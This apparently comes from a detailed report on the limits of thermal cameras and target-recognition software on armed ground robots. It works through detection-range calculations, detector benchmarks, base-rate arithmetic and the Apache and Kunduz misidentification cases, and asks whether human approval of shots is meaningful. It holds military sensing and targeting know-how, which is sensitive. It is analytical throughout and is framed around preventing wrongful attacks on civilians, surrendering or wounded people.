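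In a thermal image, faces appear as warm patches with few of the fine features that distinguish one person from another. Ordinary glass blocks the longer infrared wavelengths, so a thermal image of a car shows the temperature of the windscreen and some reflected heat, but not who is behind it. An operator could see the car's hot engine clearly but be unable to see a family inside with the windows closed.

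Posture and movement are much easier to make out in thermal images. At close range an operator can see raised hands or a limp, and a warm body stands out in total darkness. However, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs call thermal imagery very difficult for an untrained observer to interpret.

### How an image intensifier differs

An image intensifier works with reflected light, as the eye does. Starlight or moonlight from the scene enters the tube and hits a light-sensitive surface, which releases electrons. A high voltage drives the electrons through a plate of microscopic channels, which multiply them, and they then strike a screen that glows. The tube also responds to near-infrared light, which is more plentiful at night than visible light.

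A night-vision device forms its picture from reflected light, so it shows shadows, ground texture and high-contrast print, and it can show what is behind a window if there is any light inside. Its screen glows in a single colour, so it also loses the colours of the scene. The device needs some light to work. In a cellar or under thick cloud, the picture breaks up into speckle, and a man standing still against a dark hedge may blend into it because his body heat does not make him stand out.

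Nobody looks through an eyepiece on a robot, so an image intensifier tube needs a camera behind it. Some equipment combines image intensifiers with a thermal sensor. New goggles for American aircrews contain both, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center researchers deliver improved night-vision tech for air crews* (2025).

### Weather and background

A thermal imager shows differences in temperature, so a person is easier to see when their temperature differs more from the background's. A person stands out against snow but can be hard to see on a summer afternoon, when sunlit soil or a brick wall can be about as warm as a clothed body. Many surfaces pass through the same temperature around sunrise and sunset as they warm up or cool down, so a camera that worked well at midnight can give a poor picture at sunrise. Rain also tends to reduce contrast by bringing everything outdoors closer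 to one temperature.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give the example of a tank. After the tank has been driven, its engine and road wheels are hot and its outline is distinctive. Once it has cooled, the operator has to turn up the gain (the amplification of the signal) to see it at all. This also amplifies the detector's noise, so the picture gets brighter but not much more informative.

Fog and smoke weaken the signal before it reaches the camera. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, a 2015 review by Sjaardema, Smith and Birch from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that fog generally obscures visible-light cameras more than infrared ones. It adds that researchers have measured the effect poorly, partly because "heavy fog" is vague unless someone records the size and number of the droplets. A maker's range figure "depending on weather" is vague in the same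 way.

### Why robots carry a day camera as well

The Droid TW 12.7, the robot from the 45-day defence, now has a three-camera system. Yurii Poritskyi, DevDroid's chief executive, described it in an interview that Litnarovych relays in *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision*. One day camera can detect people at up to 1,000 metres, and a second, wide-angle one shows the terrain ahead. The thermal camera detects people at about 600 to 700 metres, depending on the weather.

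Thermal and day cameras complement each other. The thermal camera distinguishes a warm body from a bush, and the day camera can then show the colour of a jacket, the writing on a sign or what the person is holding. Older experiments loosely support using both. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1998 compilation in which observers needed, on average, less than half as much detail to detect a target in infrared images as in visible ones. In a 2003 test, observers did better with visible images, and the experimenter suspected that infrared had removed useful details such as paint colour. The tests in the compilation used different targets, places and observers, so its figures can't be applied directly to a robot.

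In the dark, however, the day camera shows very little, so the operator cannot use it to check the thermal picture when that check is most needed. Unless the robot also has an image intensifier or a lamp, the operator must decide from the thermal picture alone or get help from a drone.

### Johnson's criteria

In the late 1950s John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night-vision laboratory, studied how much detail an observer needs for different visual tasks. His volunteers looked through image intensifiers at scale models of military vehicles and at charts of black and white bars. For each task he calculated how many line pairs (one dark bar and one light bar) the device could just resolve across the target's smallest dimension when observers succeeded half the time.

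Sjaardema and colleagues give Johnson's results, published in 1958, as 1.0 ± 0.25 line pairs for detection, 1.4 for telling which way the object was facing, 4.0 ± 0.8 for recognition and 6.4 ± 1.5 for identification. Recognition meant naming the class of vehicle, such as a tank or a jeep, which is a finer task than telling a vehicle from a person.

Johnson's criteria were a rough in-house tool that nobody initially expected to be used outside his branch of the laboratory, but they spread because engineers needed something simple. A digital camera needs at least two pixels to show one line pair, one for the dark bar and one for the light, so anyone who knows the pixel size and the lens can convert the criteria into distances.

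### A worked example at 700 metres

At 700 metres, each pixel of a thermal camera with 12-micrometre pixels and a 50 mm lens (assumed values, not DevDroid's) covers a width of about 0.17 metres. This width is the distance multiplied by the pixel size and divided by the focal length, or 700 × 0.000012 ÷ 0.05.

The person is assumed to be 0.75 metres across, a compromise between shoulder width and body height. At 700 metres the person spans about 4.5 pixels, or 2.2 line pairs, which is more than the one line pair needed for detection but well short of the four needed for recognition. This camera provides the eight pixels needed for recognition at about 390 metres, and the almost 13 needed for identification at about 240 metres.

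These distances give only even odds. To see how fast the odds change, let N be the number of line pairs the camera resolves across the target and N50 the number at which half of the attempts succeed. Sjaardema and colleagues give the standard curve for the probability P:

P = (N/N50)^E ÷ (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N50)

The table applies Johnson's values and this curve to the assumed camera.

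| Task | Line pairs for even odds | Distance for even odds | Distance for 90% success | Chance at 700 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 1,560 m | 890 m | 97% |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 390 m | 220 m | 14% |
| Identification | 6.4 | 240 m | 140 m | 4% |

At 700 metres, an operator using this camera would almost always notice an object but would classify it correctly only about one time in seven. A commander who wanted the classification to be right nine times in ten would have to hold fire until the target was within about 220 metres. A 12.7 mm machine gun can hit targets well beyond a kilometre, several times the distance at which the operator could classify them that reliably.

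Recognition range also depends on posture. A wounded soldier lying flat may be only 0.3 metres high. Johnson measured targets by their smallest dimension, and on that measure an operator has an even chance of recognising the soldier at about 160 metres. People who are out of the fight, whom the law protects, are often on the ground, so the operator has to be closer to recognise them than to recognise someone standing.

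Doubling the focal length of the lens doubles every distance in the table, but it halves the width of the view. With a common sensor 640 pixels wide, the 50 mm lens covers a strip about 107 metres across at 700 metres, and a 100 mm lens covers about 54. With the longer lens, the operator sees the man better but is less likely to see the child off to one side. Enlarging the picture on the screen adds no detail, because it only makes the existing pixels bigger.

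DevDroid's claimed detection range of 600 to 700 metres seems believable and even modest, since Johnson's criterion gives 1,560 metres for the assumed camera. The real camera may have a shorter lens, or the company may want a better than even chance of detection. NextGen Defense, reporting the same interview, gives a range of up to 700 metres "in ideal conditions". It also says the day camera can detect weaponry at more than 1,000 metres, whereas Litnarovych's article says it can detect personnel at up to 1,000 metres. The article's headline turns this detection range into a "1-Kilometer Kill Zone", but an operator who detects something at that distance might know only that it had moved.

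### What the pixel count leaves out

The example assumes a clear picture and a plain background. Observers need more detail when the scene contains clutter, meaning other objects that resemble the target. Sjaardema and colleagues report a 1983 experiment in which observers needed 0.5 line pairs to detect a target half the time in a plain scene, and 2.5 in a heavily cluttered one. If 2.5 line pairs are needed, an observer using the assumed camera would detect a person half the time at about 625 metres, which is within DevDroid's range. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say that clutter can change the distance at which an observer finds a target by a factor of four, and that few features of a sensor's design matter as much.

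Weak contrast has a similar effect. A 2004 US Army formula relates the detail needed for detection to thermal contrast, measured in degrees, which combines the temperature difference between target and background with the variation across the target. In a scene with little clutter, the formula requires about 0.8 line pairs at a contrast of three degrees and 3.75 at half a degree. With the assumed camera, the distance at which the odds of detection are even falls from almost 1,900 metres to about 420. The Army wrote the formula for camouflaged targets and later extended it to others, so the steepness of the fall matters more than the exact figures.

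Johnson's method also works badly for modern cameras because it uses a single number, the finest bar pattern an observer can see at the target's average contrast. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call Johnson's criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they ignore everything coarser than that limit. For example, software that sharpens edges can make a vehicle easier to identify without changing the finest visible bars, so Johnson's prediction would stay the same.

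In United States practice, the Targeting Task Performance metric, or TTP, has replaced the criteria. It looks at coarse and fine detail alike. At each level of fineness it divides the target's contrast by the smallest contrast that an observer could detect through that camera and display, takes the square root, and adds up the results:

TTP = ∫ √(target contrast ÷ threshold contrast) dξ

Here ξ is the fineness of the detail, in line pairs per unit of angle. Because of the square root, contrast far above the threshold adds less than contrast just above it. Multiplying the total by the target's size and dividing by the distance gives a score. A curve much like Johnson's then converts the score into a probability. *TOD to TTP calibration* (2011) calls TTP the current standard US Army model, and Somerville (2023) describes both measures in a chapter on NV-IPM, the Army's software for predicting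 what cameras can do.

TTP is more accurate but less convenient, because it has no universal table. The score needed for even odds depends on which things the observer has to tell apart, and someone normally has to find it by experiment. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs argue that it makes no sense to ask at what distance a sensor can identify a T-72 tank. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi army had T-72s, while Egypt, an American ally, owned both T-62s and M60s. A T-72 looks much more like a T-62 than an M60, so the distance at which an observer could reliably identify a T-72 depended on which tanks Egypt sent.

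For a robot facing people on foot, this is a better guide than any row in the table. Telling a person from a cow may be easy at a distance where telling a soldier from a farmer is impossible. Johnson used vehicles, and none of his levels covers what a person is doing. Sjaardema and colleagues mention later efforts to set criteria for people's activities, such as telling a person pointing a rifle from one using an axe. An assessor who sees an "identification range" in a brochure should ask what the observers were telling apart.

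### From pixels to a box, a label and a score

Target-recognition software uses the same image the operator sees, so it can't recover detail the camera didn't record. Most current programs are neural networks. Developers train a network on thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them, adjusting its internal numbers until its own boxes and names match. The trained network then marks and names objects in new images in the same way.

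1. It passes filters over the picture. The early ones respond to edges and patches of brightness, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a warm upright shape with a rounder patch on top.
2. At many points in the picture it proposes a box, with a score for each label it knows.
3. It discards every box whose score is below a threshold.
4. Where several boxes overlap on one object, it keeps the one with the highest score.

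The operator may see only a rectangle marked "person 0.83". The score rises with resemblance to the training images. It can be read as an 83 percent chance that a person is there only if somebody has checked the software's scores against pictures from similar places and weather. The software can also report only the labels it was given, so without one for "wounded" it can't mark a person as wounded.

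Someone also has to set the threshold. Suppose that ten people and many warm rocks, animals and stoves appear in front of a robot in one night. With the threshold at 0.8, the software might mark six of the people and five other things. At 0.3, it might mark nine of the people and 60 other things. These numbers are invented, but for any given program and scene, lowering the threshold finds more targets and brings more false alarms. Engineers measure these effects with recall and precision. Recall is the share of real targets that the software marks, which rises here from 60 to 90 percent. Precision is the share of its marks that are correct, which falls from 55 to 13 percent.

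People also have thresholds for responding to what they see. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which military observers tended to react as soon as they saw something, while civilians waited until they were certain. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs note that searchers usually find a target only after a series of false alarms, which is why detection appears to need so little detail.

DevDroid's system lets the operator choose between alert modes for any movement in the picture, for people, and for military vehicles. The movement mode has close to the lowest possible threshold, so a branch in the wind could presumably set it off. Such false alarms are tolerable when the alert only prompts a person to look, as long as alerts are not so frequent that the person stops looking (the section on approval covers how operators treat them).

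On an armed robot, a high detection threshold reduces the number of rocks that the software marks as soldiers, but it also makes the software more likely to leave a civilian beside the target unmarked. An operator who relies on the software's boxes may then think that the target is alone.

DevDroid trained its software on footage from the front, which should suit it to Ukrainian conditions better than test-range footage would. NextGen Defense says the training helps the robots distinguish "hostile soldiers and equipment from other objects". But a thermal image a few pixels wide can't show whether soldiers or equipment are hostile. Neither article reports how often the system misses people or raises false alarms.

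### A recent test result

Better-documented tests have been published, mostly on vehicles. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) adapted YOLOv5, a widely used detector, to thermal images. They used a US Army dataset in which a mid-wave thermal camera filmed vehicles driving in circles in a desert, by day and by night, from one to five kilometres away. They chose four vehicle types for the experiments: a tank, a wheeled armoured vehicle, an SUV and a pickup.

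The researchers trained the program on images taken at 1 to 2.5 kilometres and tested it on other images from the same distances. It scored 99.6 percent on mean average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds and averages the result across the types of target. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one enough. At 3 kilometres, half a kilometre beyond the training range, the score fell to 37.7 percent. The program scored highest on the tank, at 62.2 percent, and lowest on the pickup, at 16.3 percent. Nearly three quarters of the boxes it labelled "pickup" at that distance were wrong.

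Even the 99.6 percent score is less impressive than it looks, because the dataset has only one minute-long video of each vehicle at each distance by day and one by night. The test images must therefore have come from the same videos as the training images, and some were probably taken within a fraction of a second of a training image. The second score better indicates how the software would perform on a new battlefield, though it may be too low, because an army could train its software at more distances. In a simpler test at longer range, which required the program to detect vehicles but not name them, the program trained at 4 to 4.5 kilometres scored 73.3 percent at 5 kilometres.

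The wider field has the same difficulty with distant targets. Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, surveyed more than 1,000 papers on infrared targets that often cover just a few pixels and have hardly any shape or texture. They conclude that no algorithm seems able to handle all the main challenges at once, partly because researchers lack a single large, realistic dataset that covers them.

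The YOLOatr result has two larger gaps for someone assessing an armed robot. Safdar and colleagues did not compare accuracy with the rate of false alarms, so a commander can't tell from the 99.6 percent figure how many false alarms to expect in an hour of watching an empty field. The Army's dataset also includes videos of people walking, but the experiments used only the vehicles.

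## How people and objects are misidentified at night

An operator can misread a thermal image in three ways. He may see a target where there is none, for example by taking a sun-warmed rock for a man. He may mistake one kind of object for another, such as a tractor for an armoured carrier. Or he may correctly identify a person but misjudge that person's status, for example by failing to recognise a civilian, a medic, a soldier from his own side, or an enemy who is wounded or trying to surrender.

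A sharper camera helps a lot to avoid misidentifying rocks and tractors. A rock differs from a man in shape and heat, and an observer can see the difference with enough pixels. Whether a man in a field is a lawful target depends on who he is, what he has been doing and whether he is still fighting. These facts are mostly invisible, and even a perfect photograph could fail to establish any of them.

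Extra detail helps a little in judging a person's status, because it can reveal raised hands, a stretcher or a rifle. But someone has to interpret these clues. Farmers own shotguns, army medics may carry light weapons to defend their patients, and a soldier with a rifle on his back may be walking over to surrender. A vehicle's type is also a weak clue. Both armies in Ukraine use the MT-LB, so an operator who identifies one correctly still has to find out whose it is.

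Published accuracy figures nearly always measure mistakes about objects, because researchers can check those against image labels. Establishing whether a person in an old video was a combatant is much harder.

### What makes the picture misleading

A camera records little of a person who is far away or mostly behind something. A man in a trench may appear only as a head and shoulders, and a man behind a hedge as a few separate warm patches that an observer could take for small animals. Cover also tends to hide evidence of a person's status first, because the hands and anything in them are often below the edge of the trench or behind the wall.

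Even a person in full view can blend into the background on a thermal sight when both have the same apparent temperature, an effect engineers call thermal crossover. It can be partial, so a clothed torso may match the wall behind it while the face stays bright. Warm objects and animals of about the right size and shape can also be mistaken for people. At long range, a standing person looks like an upright bright smudge, and so does a stove, a fence post that has been in the sun all day, or a calf facing the camera.

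The most detailed recent measurements of these effects are for small flying drones, not people. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested seven detectors from the YOLO family, which also includes the program used in the desert vehicle test. Their main dataset, CST Anti-UAV, has about 238,000 thermal frames filmed by day and night, some in fog. They used different video sequences for training and testing. The table shows the share of drones that their main reference program missed.

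| Condition | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Water scenes | 11.9% |
| Sky scenes | 22.2% |
| Building scenes | 64.3% |
| Urban scenes | 67.8% |
| No thermal crossover | 37.7% |
| Thermal crossover | 65.3% |
| Without several other moving objects | 49.4% |
| With several other moving objects | 71.8% |
| Drone covers 256 to 1,023 pixels | 34.3% |
| Drone covers fewer than 64 pixels | 70.5% |

Overall, the program missed 53.7 percent of the drones, but only 3 percent of its detections were false. A smaller program in the same family missed 41.9 percent, the lowest share of the seven programs, but more than a third of its detections were false.

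Lenhard and colleagues caution that they can't fully separate the conditions, because a drone in front of a building may also be tiny and at the same temperature as the wall. People are also larger than drones and move differently, so the percentages don't apply to soldiers. The pattern probably does, and it puts ground robots at a disadvantage. A person seen from a low vehicle usually has a field, a hedge or a house behind him, while a drone often has open sky behind it. Through the thermal camera assumed in the worked example, a person standing 700 metres away would also cover only about 30 pixels, well inside the table's smallest size class.

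### When the battlefield differs from the training images

In the drone test, drones that covered more pixels were not always easier to detect. The program missed 69 percent of the largest drones, which covered more than 1,024 pixels. Lenhard and colleagues think this is probably because such drones made up no more than 1 percent of the labelled examples, so the program had few to learn from.

The results were far worse when the whole dataset was unfamiliar. The program trained on CST missed 99.9 percent of the drones in another dataset, LRDDv3, and almost 98 percent of the boxes it drew there were false. LRDDv3's videos were filmed from a flying drone and show heat in false colours, while CST's are grey. A person would quickly adapt to the new colours, but the program had apparently learned the appearance of CST's recordings as well as that of drones.

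Changing the camera can be enough to make a recognition program less accurate. In a third dataset, two thermal cameras filmed the same flights at the same places. On the second camera's images, a program trained on that camera scored 69.0 percent in mean average precision, with a lenient rule for how well the boxes had to fit. A program trained on the first camera's images scored only 45.9 percent on the same test. In the other direction, the score fell only from 62.5 to 61.4, so a good result after one change of camera is little evidence of how the program will do after the next. Ukrainian soldiers sometimes swap a robot's weapon station, and each swap could invalidate the maker's test results.

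Some of the failures came from the electronics. When one camera automatically adjusted its contrast, the program lost a drone that was still plainly visible in the following frames. On a battlefield, a burning vehicle coming into view might well trigger the same adjustment. In other frames, the program drew boxes around characters of on-screen text, and it repeatedly misidentified aircraft as drones.

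DevDroid's training footage from the front presumably shows many soldiers under attack and few villagers, medics or men with their hands up. A program trained on it could become very good at finding people despite having almost no examples of those it would be worst to shoot.

### Looking for weapons and combining cameras

Looking for a weapon can help establish a person's status. Bhardwaj, Ramamoorthy and Goyal (2025) did this in *DEF-YOLO* for close-range surveillance that might be used to screen visitors at an airport. They filmed 25 volunteers who hid guns, knives, cleavers and scissors under their clothes, producing 6,000 thermal images. Their program found the weapons with 96.4 percent precision and 96.0 percent recall.

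The results are good, but the test conditions were easy. The images were cropped to the person, and the volunteers wore light clothes such as shirts and thin jackets. The method works best when the weapon is colder or warmer than the body. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest creating that difference by having people walk through a temperature-controlled area, but a robot has no such area in front of it. The researchers also report continuing trouble with small and thin objects. Because the volunteers carried weapons, the test gives little idea of how often the program would mistake a crutch or a spade for a gun.

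The detector found its targets more reliably than it placed boxes around them. Mean average precision was 98.4 percent when a box needed only a moderate overlap with the true one, and 70.3 percent when averaged over stricter requirements. A loosely placed box is good enough for a security guard who will search everyone in it, but it is a problem for a gunner if two people are standing close together and only one is armed.

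Pairing a thermal camera with a colour camera helps with some of this, though not always at night. In *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion*, Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of image on general object-detection benchmarks, which do not test the recognition of soldiers. They point out that both images can be weak in the same scene, one with blurred texture and the other with low contrast, so neither can fill in what the other lacks. In one comparison, their method scored 83.3 percent by the moderate-overlap rule and 40.3 percent over the stricter range. It did better than the two older designs they tried, but still left a lot of uncertainty about an object's exact boundaries.

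### The same program in a trench and in a village

Suppose a program could tell combatants from civilians, which none of the programs above can do. It flags 90 percent of combatants and wrongly flags 10 percent of civilians. How far a commander can trust a flag still depends on what share of the people in front of the robot are combatants.

Suppose a program flags 90 percent of combatants as combatants, but also wrongly flags 10 percent of civilians. Along a trench line with 90 combatants and 10 civilians, it would flag 81 combatants and one civilian, so 99 percent of its flags would be right. In a village with 10 combatants and 90 civilians, it would flag nine of each, so only half of its flags would be right. The program's error rates are the same in both places, but more of its flags are wrong in the village because most of the people there are civilians.

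The odds make the arithmetic easy to repeat for other places:

odds that a flagged person is a combatant = odds before the flag × (0.9 ÷ 0.1)

A flag multiplies the odds that a person is a combatant by nine, raising them from 9:1 to 81:1 at the trench and from 1:9 to 1:1 in the village. For a flag in the village to be right 99 percent of the time, the program would have to flag only about one civilian in a thousand instead of one in ten.

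A commander therefore can't tell from the maker's accuracy figure alone how often the robot will be wrong in a given place. Knowing the place can also help more than improving the program. If a crew has good evidence that the civilians have left, most of the danger in the example disappears. But if that evidence is a week old, civilians may have returned, and the crew could be facing the village case without knowing it.

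A second check helps much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If a drone crew with the same error rates as the program also looked at everyone flagged in the village, and its mistakes were unrelated to the program's, 90 percent of the people flagged by both would be combatants. But if the crew looked at a similar dim picture and was fooled by the same things, or accepted what it had heard over the radio, the figure would stay close to 50 percent. Official investigations describe two night attacks in which crews repeatedly asked for confirmation and received it from people who had no separate view of the target.

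### The Apache attack of 17 February 1991

*Operation Desert Storm* (1993), an inquiry by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes many doubtful sightings by American ground troops one night during the Gulf War. The troops had moved a few kilometres into Iraq and were watching for enemy vehicles through thermal sights. Gunners reported hot spots more than six kilometres away. Their commander said that at such distances the sights showed only a "blip of light" without shape or outline. Earlier blips had turned out to be camels and barrels. One company fired an anti-tank missile at a group of suspected vehicles, but a later search found no trace of the vehicle it was thought to have hit.

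The ground commander then asked for three Apache attack helicopters, and the engagement that followed went wrong. The helicopters' battalion commander flew as gunner in the lead aircraft. He spotted two armoured vehicles and used a laser to measure their position, which his computer stored.

1. His screen listed several stored positions, and he read out the wrong line. It was the position of a suspected enemy that the ground troops had given him earlier, more than five kilometres from the vehicles he was looking at.
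2. The ground commander recognised the position as that of the earlier sighting, said that these were enemy vehicles and told him to destroy them.
3. The gunner checked again and misread the screen again. He made this mistake at least three times before the attack.
4. A second helicopter's system gave nearly the right position, and the third supported it. The officer in the second helicopter assumed that his own navigation system was faulty.
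5. The gunner said he hoped the vehicles weren't friendly, and fired two missiles.

The missiles destroyed two American vehicles, a Bradley fighting vehicle and an M113 carrier, killing two soldiers and wounding six. The gunner and the ground commander had each taken the other's words as confirmation, though both were relying on the same number.

GAO concluded that human error was the main cause of the attack and found no equipment failure that led to it. It said fatigue may have contributed, since the gunner had slept less than three hours the previous night. The gunner said that the ground commander had pestered him to fire.

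The sights still contributed to the mistake. From more than three kilometres away, the gunner correctly recognised the targets as armoured vehicles but couldn't tell which army they belonged to. Under the procedures he had trained with, a crew that could not identify a target by sight needed a report from friendly forces that fitted the target's position. Because he couldn't identify the vehicles through the sights, the decision depended on the position, which he had misread.

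Darkness does not fully explain what happened either. Two days earlier, another gunner from the same battalion had fired a missile at a Bradley in clear daylight after mistaking it for an enemy vehicle. The missile missed only because he had selected the wrong aiming system.

### The Kunduz hospital strike of 3 October 2015

In Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, the crew of an American AC-130U gunship watched a hospital compound for 68 minutes, then fired 211 rounds over half an hour. The AC-130U is a large aircraft with side-firing guns, low-light television and an infrared sensor. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) lists 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016), which ran the hospital, gives 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

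The intended target was a building thought to be held by the Taliban, about 400 metres from the hospital. The gunship had taken off early without its usual briefing, and one of its communications systems failed on the way. After avoiding a threat from the ground, it flew in a position that made its sensors less precise. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the system pointed to an open field. The crew searched nearby and found a large compound, which was the hospital.

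The navigator asked whether this was the right place. Neither the soldier directing air strikes from the ground nor his commander could see it. The commander asked the Afghan forces, who said it was the right place. The crew then reported nine men in the compound. One crew member had already said he couldn't tell whether the people walking around were carrying anything. The soldier on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine were hostile.

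The crew nearly discovered the mistake once the aircraft was directly over the city, when someone entered the coordinates again and the sensors pointed to the correct building. The crew asked for a description of the target and was told that it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The ground force later agreed that the main building was T-shaped. The hospital fitted this description well enough, and the crew went back to it. As the aircraft closed in, a sensor operator warned that the target might be wrong, according to Texas Public Radio (2016). The crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. Hospital staff began calling American officials at 2:19, but the firing continued until 2:38.

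US Central Command's (CENTCOM's) *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* blames human errors made worse by failures of process and equipment. Limits on what the sensors could show were part of the problem. The crew could not see what people were holding, and CENTCOM found that the hospital had no recognised medical emblem that the crew could readily see at night. It is hard to judge what else the images showed because the military blacked out much of this in the published report.

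But the decisive mistakes concerned information that no camera on the aircraft could have supplied. The hospital had been on the American list of protected sites for almost a year. The crew did not have the list at hand, and nobody compared the compound's coordinates with it before the attack. The soldier on the ground judged nine people hostile because of what he believed about the building, so a sharper picture of nine unarmed men might not have changed his mind. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that his judgment directly violated the command's guidance.

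In the 45-day defence of the intersection in Ukraine, the robot's operator fired after someone else had confirmed a threat. An assessor of such an arrangement should check whether the person confirming saw the same object as the operator, at the same time, and had a reason other than its location to call it hostile.

### A robot and one soldier in the dark

The few published night fights between armed robots and infantry raise similar questions. A video that appeared in February 2026 shows a Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun closing in on a lone Russian soldier in an alley. Axe (2026), in *A Ukrainian Gun 'Bot Sneaked Up On A Russian Soldier At Night*, calls the encounter one of the first night gunfights between a robot and a human soldier. The robot had a thermal camera, and the soldier apparently had no night vision. The robot fired a few bursts and seems to have killed him.

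A drone with its own thermal camera was helping the gun robot. Euromaidan Press' *A Ukrainian gun 'bot saw a Russian soldier in the dark* says it is unclear which machine spotted the soldier first and whether the drone was armed. The article doesn't mention any attempt to surrender. It also doesn't report what the crew knew about the soldier before firing, beyond what the video shows.

The thermal camera could show that a person was in the alley, but people may live in the buildings beside it. If the crew knew that he was a Russian soldier who was still fighting, some of that knowledge probably came from elsewhere, such as earlier drone footage or reports that nobody else was left in the area. There is no particular reason to think the crew got it wrong. The man may have been carrying a rifle in plain view, and a soldier who is hiding can still be a lawful target.

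The fight also shows that the robot's advantage at night can affect whether people surrender, however clear its picture is. A man who doesn't know that a gun is pointing at him has no reason to put his hands up. The laws of war don't generally require an attacker to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before the first shot, so this doesn't make the attack unlawful. But a man's failure to signal surrender at night is weak evidence that he wants to go on fighting.

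### Recognising surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. An army that sends out a robot whose camera is too poor to show raised hands therefore can't safely assume that the poor picture will excuse an attack on someone who is surrendering.

Surrender signals may not be visible in a thermal image. At 700 metres, a forearm is narrower than one pixel of the thermal camera assumed earlier, so a man with his hands up might look like a slightly taller smudge. A handwritten sign like the one in the Kharkiv region would probably be unreadable through a thermal camera.

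Someone also has to watch a person for long enough to understand what he is doing. In a single frame, a man with an arm in the air may be surrendering, climbing out of a trench or throwing a grenade. A few seconds of video usually make the difference clear. The detectors that Lenhard and colleagues tested examine each frame separately, so a program of that kind would need an additional method to tell these actions apart.

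Infantry can shout instructions to a man who is surrendering, but the crew of a robot without a loudspeaker can only stop firing, and a frightened man may not understand what that means or know which way to walk. Someone must also come forward to take him prisoner or guide him to people who can.

Soldiers sometimes fake a surrender to get close to the enemy. This is dangerous for infantry, who may have only a second to decide whether to shoot and could be killed if they are wrong. Unless friendly soldiers are nearby, a robot's crew can risk being deceived now and then, so robots could in principle make surrender safer than it has been in most wars.

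It is hard to tell from reported captures whether they do so in practice, because armies like to publicise prisoners. If a robot shot a man who was trying to surrender, he would look much like any other enemy killed in the crew's report.

### Recognising wounds

Wounded people are harder to recognise because many can't signal. A warm shape lying still may be someone asleep, taking cover, bleeding to death or recently dead. A wound protects a fighter from attack only if it has put him out of the fight, so the operator has to judge what he can still do, and may have little evidence beyond whether and how he moves and whether he reaches for a weapon.

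Base rates matter here too. Few of the people in view are likely to be wounded before the first burst of fire, but many may be afterwards, so the same shape on the screen is then more likely to be a wounded person, whom the law protects.

In one of the two investigated attacks, after an Apache's missiles struck, the gunner saw people walking away from the burning vehicles and told the other two crews to shoot them. Almost at once, a ground commander reported that the vehicles might be American, and a cease-fire order followed. All six survivors were injured but could still walk. Had they been Iraqis, some might still have been lawful targets, but the gunner had no good way to tell which.

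Doctors Without Borders treats the wounded from every side, so its hospital in Kunduz may well have had Taliban fighters among its patients. Even if the soldier on the ground had been right that Taliban were in the compound, the law of war protected the hospital and any fighters who were too badly hurt to fight.

Software might eventually help identify people who are surrendering or wounded, if developers trained it to mark raised hands, crawling or people carrying a casualty. Developers could set the detection threshold low, accepting many mistaken alerts in order to miss fewer of these people, because a false alarm would usually cause a delay of a few seconds. A false alarm from software that looks for targets can get someone killed. Developers would first need night footage of surrendering and wounded people, filmed with the camera the robot carries.

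## Whether the operator's approval is a real decision

An operator who would have approved the shot whatever the image showed has not made a real decision, even if the robot did not fire until he approved. Armies that keep a human in the loop expect that person to catch the software's mistakes. How many he catches depends on what he can see besides the alert, how much time he has, how tired he is and what happens to him if he refuses.

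### One alert at night

Suppose a robot is watching a field at two in the morning. A tone sounds, and a box labelled "person 0.83" appears on the operator's screen around a pale shape 600 metres away. The gun will fire only if he approves.

The box helps the operator find the shape, but it can also make him stop searching too early. People tend to stop looking once they have found a target, an effect called "satisfaction of search". *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the risks of automatic target cues. If the screen enlarges the boxed area and crops the rest, the operator may never see a second person ten metres away.

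The operator may also have a map, his orders, a radio and perhaps video from a drone. He can learn more about the person's status from these than from the box, though a radio report adds nothing if the sender was looking at the same box.

The operator often has more time than he may feel he has. A man walking straight towards the robot needs almost seven minutes to cover 600 metres, which may be enough to bring a drone overhead. The operator loses that time if the man is about to disappear behind a house, or if friendly infantry nearby are under fire. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) compares a badly designed handover to a self-driving car that suddenly returns control in difficult traffic, where the driver is blamed for a design that never gave him a chance to take over.

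Refusing also has a price, and a standard formula from signal detection theory gives an idea of its effect. Let W be the harm the operator sees in a wrong shot and M the harm he sees in letting a real target go. If he acts consistently on those values, he approves when the probability that the shape is a target is greater than

W ÷ (W + M)

If an operator considers a wrong shot nine times as bad as a missed target, he needs to be 90 percent sure before he fires. If his commander then shouts at him for letting two soldiers escape, and a missed target starts to feel as bad as a wrong shot, he will fire when he is 50 percent sure, although nothing in the picture has changed. This calculation describes the pressure on him. It is not a legal standard, because the law requires him to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian.

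### How often people give way to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it well enough. It can lead a person to act on a wrong alert, or to overlook something because no alert appeared. An operator could shoot a farmer the software marked as a soldier, or fail to notice a child it did not mark.

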